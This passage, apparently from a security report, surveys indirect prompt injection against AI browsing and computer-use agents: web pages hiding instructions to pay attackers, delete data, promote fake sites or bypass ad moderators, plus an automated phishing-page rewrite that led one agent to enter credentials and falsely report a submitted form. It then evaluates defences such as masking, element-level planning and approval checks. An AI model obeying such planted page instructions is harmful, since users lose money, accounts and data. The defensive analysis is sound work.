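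The remaining injections ranged from jokes to attempted sabotage. Some website owners told AI assistants to change their tone, add context to a summary or recommend the owner's business over others. Some tried to keep AI systems away, including one who sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and others told the AI system to delete all files on the user's machine. Google considers the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed and attributes most of what it found to individuals running experiments or pranks. It saw little sign of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

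The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say what share of injections were malicious.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026, does break its findings down by purpose. The severity ratings are Unit 42's own.

| What the injection tries to achieve | Share | Severity |
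|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe | 28.6% | Low |
| Destroy data | 14.2% | Critical |
| Get harmful content past an AI moderator | 9.5% | High |
| Stop AI systems from using the page | 8.1% | Medium |
| Promote a malicious site in AI recommendations | 8.1% | High |
| Make an unauthorised payment | 6.2% | High |
| Other | 24.8% | Not given |

The four named categories rated high or critical add up to 38% of the injections. The ratings reflect how much harm an injection could do if it worked, not how likely it is to work. One of the "data destruction" cases is a single line in a page's code telling the AI to delete its database, which looks much like the pranks Google describes. The other three categories, which cover scams, malicious sites and payments, make up about 24% of the injections.

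Unit 42's closest figure for jokes is the share in its irrelevant-output category, because it describes low-severity injections as playful, protective or non-malicious. It gives no separate figure for ordinary marketing, such as a Costa Rican spa's website that tells AI systems to write only positive reviews. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of pages, so its shares can't be used to estimate how common injections are on the web.

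Injections were hidden less often than the published demonstrations might suggest. Visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, although some of it sat in page footers that few visitors read. In 85.2% of cases the wording relied on social engineering, such as claiming special authority or presenting the request as a compliance task.

Unit 42 describes a scam page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The scammers claimed in the text that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement, much as Guardio claimed on its PromptFix page that an AI was allowed to solve the CAPTCHA. The scammers wanted the AI to let the advertisement through, not to click or run anything. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

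The security company Forcepoint also looked for injections on live sites, and its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten verified examples, including attempts to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

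### Hidden text that asks agents to pay

The clearest evidence of criminal intent comes from the security company Zscaler. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a website that was disguised as documentation for a Python library. The site's creators filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for the library, or for help with an error, might find it.

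In text placed outside the visible page, the attacker told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The attacker repeated this claim in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary that websites provide for search engines. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake key. As with PromptFix, the harmful step looked like part of the user's task.

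The site also showed the payment options to human visitors, so its creators could make money from both people and agents. Zscaler traced ten such sites to one GitHub account. One of them, a page selling running shoes, also appears in Unit 42's March report, so the operation had been running for at least four months.

Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text with instructions for AI systems to treat the copy as the official site and rank it first in answers to questions about DeBank. The victim would be a person who followed the AI system's recommendation to the fraudulent site.

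To test whether the hidden text could work, Zscaler built an agent and ran it on 26 language models in a sandbox. The agent could browse and make payments with no spending limit. Four models made the payment on the fake documentation site: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake DeBank site in one set-up, but no model did when the agent also had the real site for comparison. Zscaler reports how many models failed but not the number of attempts. An agent in a commercial product would probably have more safeguards.

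Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but it reports agents paying only in its own test and identifies no user who lost money. The attacker's wallet had received money, though in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks those payments may come from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless attributes financial losses to the two campaigns.

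The small price may be deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that charges of $1 to $5 could avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. A user might also overlook a $3 charge, which would make confirmed victims harder to find.

### The search for a fake verification page

None of the cases that Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler describe in detail presents an agent with a CAPTCHA or similar check. One of the ten linked sites in Zscaler's list belongs to a project called "bot-compliance-middleware". The name suggests that the site might pose as a check on automated visitors, but Zscaler doesn't describe its contents.

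MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Clickbait* covers deceptive web pages that lead computer-use agents or AI browsers to click buttons, copy code or visit particular pages. MITRE notes that a successful attack can end with the agent running malicious code on the user's computer. The entry therefore covers both PromptFix and AI ClickFix.

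Each technique in the catalogue has a maturity rating. As MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains, "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE added AI Agent Clickbait in November 2025 and still rated it "Demonstrated" in its data from July 2026.

This rating is informative because other attacks on agents in the same data have a higher rating. MITRE rates AI Agent Tool Poisoning as "Realized", for example, meaning real attackers have tampered with the tools agents use. But MITRE can only record incidents that somebody has reported, so the rating may lag behind what criminals do.

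### Why attack an agent instead of a person?

A scam that targets people has to work on victims with different habits and suspicions, while many users of a browser agent rely on the same model and software. An attacker can therefore rehearse on the agent in advance, as Zenity did with Comet. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* argues that once a scam page works on an agent, it works on everyone who uses that agent. This is too strong, because results vary between runs and users ask for different things.

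Guardio tested how quickly such a rehearsal could produce a working phishing page, in an experiment The Hacker News (2026) covered in March. In the scenario, a user who has received a message from a pet shop asks Comet to log in to their account there and submit a refund form. The shop's login page is a phishing page. Guardio intercepted the data passing between Comet and Perplexity's servers, which included the agent's reasoning about what looked suspicious. A second AI system used that reasoning to rewrite the page, and the test started again with the same request.

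The first version of the page was deliberately crude, and Comet gave a strong warning. Its warnings became milder as the page improved. On the fourth version, Comet raised no serious concerns, entered the user's login details and reported submitting a refund form that did not exist. The whole process took less than four minutes.

Some of the features Comet flagged were appeals to fear and urgency, which often work on people. In Guardio's earlier Wells Fargo test, Comet accepted a real phishing page without any such changes. The newer experiment suggests that an attacker can automate the changes when an agent resists.

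It is still a single reported run against one browser. Guardio doesn't say whether the final page worked again, or whether it fooled Comet when users worded their requests differently. The page had no fake CAPTCHA and ran no code. Guardio also didn't run the experiment without the intercepted reasoning, so it is unclear how much the reasoning helped. The company recommends that agents stop without explaining exactly why, which would give attackers less information but also tell users less about the danger.

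Criminals also have reasons to keep targeting people for now. ClickFix still works on them, far more people use an ordinary browser than a browser agent, and many browser agents cannot run a command. The shared software that makes an agent attractive to attackers also lets its developer fix a weakness for all users at once, which is impossible with human victims.

Google expects prompt injection to become more worthwhile for attackers. It writes that the technique used to be difficult and unreliable because AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action. Agents have since become more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their own work.

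A criminal can also target people and agents with the same page, as Zscaler's fake documentation site did. Adding a few lines for agents to an existing ClickFix page would take very little work. The main drawback for the attacker is that a security scanner might recognise the added text and flag a page it would otherwise have missed.

### Why criminal pages could go unnoticed

The scans can miss some attacks. Google and Forcepoint searched for familiar phrases, but a story about a special CAPTCHA doesn't need to contain any of them. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login or disallows crawling. Phishing pages often exist only briefly, so a monthly archive could miss them too.

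A website can also show different content to different visitors, as the one in *A Whole New World* did. OffSeq's *New AI-Targeted Cloaking Attack Tricks AI Crawlers Into Citing Fake Info* describes how the AI security company SPLX demonstrated something similar on ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity, using a website that checked how each visitor identified itself. CyberMaterial compares this to the old trick of showing search engines a different page from the one people see. A researcher who opened such a site in an ordinary browser would find nothing wrong. SPLX showed that the method works but did not show that criminals use it against agents.

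Unit 42 found a related trick on a live scam site. The "military glasses" page used a script that waited before decoding some of its hidden instructions for AI systems, so that a quick security scan would finish before they appeared.

After a successful attack, it might not be clear that an AI agent was involved. Comet works inside the user's browser and accounts, so a shop or bank may take its actions for the user's. If an agent ran a ClickFix command, the malware on the computer could be the same as in an ordinary ClickFix case, and an investigator might assume the user had pasted the command. The agent's developer is better placed to tell the difference. Guardio found that Comet sends screenshots and details of its actions to Perplexity's servers, but outsiders normally can't examine such records.

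The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no criminal has tried a fake verification page on an agent, but stronger evidence that there has been no large campaign. Security companies already watch closely for ClickFix pages, and some of them would probably have reported a version for agents if it had spread as widely as ClickFix.

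## What stops a fooled agent from doing harm?

Training and detectors lower the chance that a model accepts a fake verification page, but some attacks still get past them. Other defences can then limit the damage by restricting what the agent reads, what a page can make it do, what it can reach, and what it can do without a person's approval. An attack meets these restrictions in roughly that order.

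### Removing text that people can't see

The PromptFix story was in invisible text, so the simplest defence is to delete such text before the model receives the page. The browser already calculates each element's colour, size and position to draw it. The agent's software can use this information to remove text that matches its background, is one pixel high or lies outside the visible page. On Guardio's page, this filter would have left an ordinary checkbox with no story about why an AI could skip the usual hand-off. It would also have removed the off-screen payment instructions on the fake library site that Zscaler found.

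A filter of this kind does not block visible instructions. Rehberger's AI ClickFix page and LayerX's BioShocking game both used visible text, which was also the most common delivery method in Unit 42's survey. If hidden text stops working, an attacker can make the text visible, at a greater risk of being noticed.

The filter's developers also have to choose the contrast level below which it removes text. Setting it at the accessibility guidelines' minimum would delete some legible text, while setting it much lower would let nearly invisible text through.

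Accessibility labels create a different problem, because legitimate ones are invisible too. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a search button on the Sam's Club website that has no text except its label. A filter that deleted everything the browser doesn't draw would leave the agent with a nameless button. OpenAI asks website owners to add such labels so that Atlas can use their pages more reliably, according to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). But Boisvert and colleagues hid successful attacks in these labels. A filter that deleted only long labels could still miss an attack, because a false claim about a CAPTCHA can be short.

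A detector looks for the malicious instruction itself, so it doesn't need to determine whether the text is visible. Perplexity developed one called BrowseSafe. A follow-up test set, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), provides several views of each attacked page and a harmless version for comparison. The harmless version matters for fake CAPTCHAs because a detector that flagged every verification page would catch all the fake ones but be useless on real websites.

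*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any type of attack. It considers even a very low failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking.

### Masking what strangers wrote

Untrusted content masking hides text based on who wrote it, not how it looks. Nikolić and colleagues designed it for honest websites that carry other people's text, such as reviews, comments and advertisements. The site's owner marks the parts of the page that contain such text. Software then replaces each marked part with a placeholder, which shows the agent that there is a review, for example, but omits its words.

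When a task depends on the hidden text, the agent can send a question about a placeholder to a second model, which reads that text separately. The second model can reply only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A malicious review might cause a wrong answer, but the agent can't receive a sentence from it saying to visit another site. As long as the owner has marked the page correctly, text in the marked areas cannot give the agent new instructions.

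Nikolić and colleagues tested this on GitLab, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems. They strengthened an existing set of attacks with 12 malicious goals, because the original versions no longer worked on recent models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a defensive prompt and 0% with masking. When the researchers left the one element containing the attack unmarked, the rate rose to 6%. A single marking mistake was therefore enough to remove the guarantee, though with so few goals, the difference between 6% and 8% means little.

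Masking made agents only slightly less useful. On ten websites that the researchers built, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to process. On GitLab, masked agents could not do tasks that required free text from a stranger, such as finding a contributor's name, unless a user was available to approve the extracted words.

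Marking a site's untrusted areas by hand took 15 to 30 rules. The researchers also had a model infer these areas from the page's structure, with all text removed so that it could not mislead the model. The model found every type of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

Masking would have stopped Brave's attack on Comet, which put its instructions in a stranger's Reddit comment. It would not have stopped PromptFix, because the attacker owned the whole page and had no reason to mark any of it as untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues assume the site owner is honest, and suggest using masking on a list of trusted sites and less reliable defences elsewhere. They also don't cover attackers who can run scripts on an honest site, which leaves out many of the hacked websites that host ClickFix pages.

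### Disabling what the task doesn't need

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a defence that needs no help from website owners and limits what the agent can do. In its example, a user asks an agent to order a bow tie, and a malicious product review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The agent needs the shop's product pages and checkout but not its account settings, so Prismata disables the settings button regardless of what is in the review.

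Prismata decides which buttons, links and fields the task needs by showing them to a model one at a time. The model receives only the user's request, the element and the containers around it in the page code, so a review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision.

In Prismata, a separate step works out who wrote each part of the page. It starts with the outermost container and moves inwards, and once it marks a container as less trusted, it can't give anything inside a higher trust level. Websites usually put a heading such as "Reviews" above their reviews, so Prismata can often classify the section before a model reads its contents. Ordinary software then removes content that the task doesn't need, makes any remaining content from other people read-only, and rejects any click that the labels don't permit.

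An attacker could still influence the labels by placing text in a container around a button that has no heading or other clue before it. This seems to be rare on real websites. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content and found 94 in that position, about 0.1%.

They then tested three kinds of malicious pop-up on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content. The figures are averages of three runs.

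| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed without Prismata | Tasks completed with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Says to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| No pop-up | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The shortcut pop-up is the most like PromptFix because it offers an easy way to finish the user's task. It was the only pop-up that ever got past Prismata. Without an attack, the agent completed about a ninth fewer tasks when Prismata was on. Across 20 tasks, the cost of running the models rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and the labelling models took more processing time than the agent.

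Prismata also assumes that the website is honest, and it reads only text. It permits whatever the task needs, so if the user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read reviews, and fake ones can still mislead it.

### Tying each action to its source

Some attacks contain no instruction to mask or detect. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* describes text that imitates data the agent relies on, such as the identifier of a button or the name of a comment's author. The agent keeps working on the user's task but with false information. In the Claude in Chrome test, for example, the agent clicked the purchase button while trying to read more of a review.

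The method exploits how loosely models read punctuation. Ordinary software treats a quotation mark inside a comment as part of the comment, but a model may take it for the end of the comment and read the attacker's next words as a separate, trustworthy entry. This can happen even when the software has marked the punctuation as plain text. Across six models, the attack success rate on web page data ranged from 33.3% to 100%. Defences that held the success rate of ordinary injected instructions to at most 0.7% let through up to 50% of these attacks.

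INTACT, the system Iqbal proposes, reduces what such text can affect by giving a model one page element at a time. The model also receives the user's request and a short log of the steps so far, which leaves out the other elements' text. It decides whether the task needs the current element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. The model never handles the element's identifier. Software attaches the decision to the element the model was considering, so a fake identifier in a review should have no effect.

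INTACT then checks what the element can do. If a paragraph of text tells the agent to click it, INTACT rejects the click because the element is only text. INTACT also records which company's script created each element, and asks the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party. Browsers normally treat whatever a third party's script writes into a page as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, this hid the source of 58.7% of third-party elements.

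In one of Iqbal's examples, a payment company adds an invisible, off-screen field to its form on a shop's checkout page, with a request for the names of the items in the cart. An agent that plans from the whole page types in the names. INTACT's model doesn't have the names when it considers that field, so it can't fill them in.

Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with added attacks. The model had instructions to obey any injected request, so the results show what happens after an agent is fooled, not how often agents are fooled. A conventional agent that planned from the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a proposed action, which the user would still have had to approve. The results varied greatly with the attacker's goal.

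| What the attacker's text requests | Where the text is | Conventional agent | INTACT, before asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action on another element | In the main page | 72.4% | 0.7% |
| An action on another element | In an embedded frame | 75.8% | 2.2% |
| An action on the attacker's own element | In the main page | 79.1% | 43.6% |
| An action on the attacker's own element | In an embedded frame | 64.8% | 4.8% |

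Most of the attacks that got through used an attacker's "Continue" button. On its own, the button looked like the next step in a form, and a checkbox on a fake verification page might too. INTACT would have asked the user about these buttons because they came from third parties. On a page like the one in PromptFix, the checkbox belongs to the site itself, so this rule would not prompt a question. INTACT would stop a story elsewhere on the page from influencing the decision about the checkbox, but the attacker could put the story in the checkbox's label. Like masking and Prismata, INTACT assumes the site's owner is honest.

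INTACT is also slow. Planning a typical task took 83 seconds instead of 2.5, although the cost only roughly doubled, to less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that making more of the model calls in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5 seconds. INTACT's plan was unsuitable on 3.7% of tasks where the conventional plan was suitable, according to a model that judged both. Neither agent carried out its plan in this test, so the loss in practice could be different. Comparing several elements, such as to find the cheapest of ten flights, is especially difficult for a model that sees one element at a time.

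### Fixing the plan in advance

The agent can also decide on its actions before it sees any web page. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues applied this idea to computer-use agents in a January 2026 paper. One model reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, with alternatives for situations that might arise. A second model looks at the screen while the program runs. It can report where a button is or whether a login page has appeared, but it can't add a step.

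This guarantees that the agent performs only actions in the original plan. A plan for reading test results on a website would not include opening a terminal, so Rehberger's AI ClickFix page could not have made the agent run a command. The guarantee also applies on a website that the attacker owns, a case that the three previous defences exclude.

Because the planning model has to anticipate many situations, an average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 points where it could take different paths, and about half of each plan went unused. With fixed plans, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28% of 109 desktop tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It had completed all 109 without this restriction. The 57% figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A fixed plan also can't handle a task whose steps are in the page itself, such as following installation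 instructions.

An attacker can still influence which path the agent takes through the plan. Many websites show a cookie notice, so the plans included a routine step to find and close one. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. At that step, the second model found the advertisement, and the agent followed its plan and clicked it, which opened the attacker's website.

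The researchers tried two extra checks. The first compared the screen with the page code. It stopped the attack for simple image advertisements, because the code identified them as advertising, but failed for a more flexible type, where the attacker could change that label. The second asked another model to review the notice. It didn't work well either, because any version that reliably caught fake notices also rejected real ones.

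A fake CAPTCHA could exploit the same weakness if the plan told the agent to click a checkbox whenever a verification page appeared. If the plan called for a hand-off instead, PromptFix's story about an exception would have no effect because the planning model would never read it, but the attacker could still cause an unnecessary hand-off.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Developers can also remove the tools and access that an attack needs, which works no matter why the model made the mistake. Removing the terminal stops AI ClickFix, but it doesn't stop harm within the browser, and most developers would have little use for a coding assistant without a terminal.

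A developer who wants to keep the agent's terminal access can restrict individual steps. Blocking web pages from writing to the clipboard would have stopped the main version of AI ClickFix, where a script placed the command there, but not the version where the agent typed a visible command. Blocking all of a page's scripts is stricter, but it breaks many ordinary websites, and a plain link can still start a download.

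Scanning downloads can catch known malware before it runs. Guardio's file was harmless, so it contained nothing for a scanner to detect, and new malware may also get through. A stricter browser could block every download the user didn't request. This would have stopped PromptFix, unless the browser counted the user's request for test results as permission to download a file.

Operating systems have their own controls, but some of them depend on a person. For example, macOS can warn someone who pastes a suspicious command into its terminal. This warning protects the user only if the agent can't respond to it. A computer-use agent that can might dismiss it, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked "Authorize" on a fake security message in tests by Ding and colleagues.

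Keeping accounts separate limits the damage within the browser. Brave's attack on Comet needed the user to be logged in to Gmail, and Zenity's attack on Atlas needed the user to be logged in to WhatsApp. Neither would have worked in a browser profile logged in to only the site the task required, though working this way is less convenient.

Google has built a version of this restriction into Chrome and described the design in December 2025. CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome* reports that the agent can read some websites relevant to the task and can also act on others. The agent is limited to these relevant sites, so one signing up for a newsletter should have no access to WhatsApp. Limiting the agent to relevant sites is less useful when the user sends it straight to the malicious page, because that page is then part of the task.

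Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. 9to5Google reports that the critic receives a description of the action but not the page's content, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent must replan or return control to the user. It would probably reject a step that opened the user's email during an unrelated task. A checkbox click would be harder to judge, because clicks on fake and real CAPTCHAs could have the same description.

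Running the agent on an isolated machine protects the user's files, but not any secrets stored on that machine, as the Cursor cloud flaw showed. The machine also needs some outside connection, which an attacker can use to send data out, as PromptArmor did with Claude Cowork. An isolated machine is safest when it starts empty for each task, holds only the account the task needs, and can connect only to the necessary websites.

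### When approval helps

A person can stop an attack that has passed every other defence, provided they know what they are approving. Iqbal points out that browsers already rely on a person watching, for example when they ask before a site uses the camera or show the site's address. An agent makes many of these decisions without that person.

In the worst case, the agent approves a request for access itself, and no person sees the consent screen. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies attacks in which text on a page leads an agent to authorise access that the user never mentioned in the task. The paper proposes leaving the model unchanged and adding a check on the server that receives the approval. The server compares the requested access with what the user's task allows, and can refuse the request even if the agent has approved it.

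Even when the user is asked for permission, the request may not contain enough information. In the agent data injection research from July 2026, Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which element it would click. A user who wanted to read more of a review could reasonably approve a click that landed on the purchase button. A useful request would name the button and its effect, such as "Buy this item for $40". The software would have to get those details from the page's actual structure, because a misled model would describe the wrong button.

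Even when a request is accurate, users may approve a harmful action because they don't recognise the danger, as with the command in the Cursor test. Asking about every click would make this more likely, because people would soon approve requests without reading them.

Asking the user to approve only unusual or serious actions helps. Chrome requires approval for purchases and for access to banking and medical sites, according to *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*. Under INTACT's rule, which covers only third-party elements, the user would have been asked nothing in 979 of Iqbal's 1,091 tasks. In about half of the other 112, the question would have been about a cookie or privacy notice. Both policies can miss a fake verification page, INTACT's because the checkbox belongs to the site itself and Chrome's because the browser may not know that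 the page claims to be medical.

Agents usually hand CAPTCHAs to the user, which is also a form of approval and would have given Guardio's user a chance to notice the strange page. But if an agent stops at a ClickFix page and asks its user to finish the check, the user becomes the target and sees the same instructions that already fool people without agents. The agent's software could reduce this risk by showing the site's real address and reminding the user that a genuine CAPTCHA never requires pasting a command into the computer.

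### The blood-test page in four set-ups

Suppose an agent believes the story on Guardio's blood-test page and clicks the button. Suppose also that the file is real malware and that the attacker has added a ClickFix command to the page. The table shows what could happen in four set-ups if no other defence blocks the attack.

| Set-up | The downloaded file | The command | What the attacker could reach |
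|---|---|---|---|
| A computer-use agent on the user's own desktop | Lands on the user's disk, and the agent could open it | The agent could run it in the terminal | The user's files, saved passwords and open accounts |
| A browser agent in the user's own browser | Lands on the user's disk, but the agent can't start it | The agent can't run it, but might pass it on to the user | The accounts open in the browser, and the whole computer if the user opens the file or runs the command |
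| An agent with a terminal on an isolated machine | Lands on the isolated machine, and the agent could open it | The agent could run it there | The files, keys and accounts on that machine, and anything it can connect to |
| A browser agent on an isolated machine with no command tool | Lands on the isolated machine, but the agent can't start it | The agent can't run it | The accounts open in that browser |

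Guardio's test with Comet used the second set-up. Running the agent on an isolated machine would keep the file off the user's disk, unless the user later copied the "test results" to their own computer.

The fourth set-up is the safest, but an agent with no accounts can't fetch real blood test results, because the clinic will normally require a login. If the user gives the agent the login details, it might enter them on the fake page, and isolation would not stop the attacker from receiving them. It is safer for the user to open the clinic's real website on the isolated machine and log in personally. The agent can then look for the results without following the link in the message or knowing the password.
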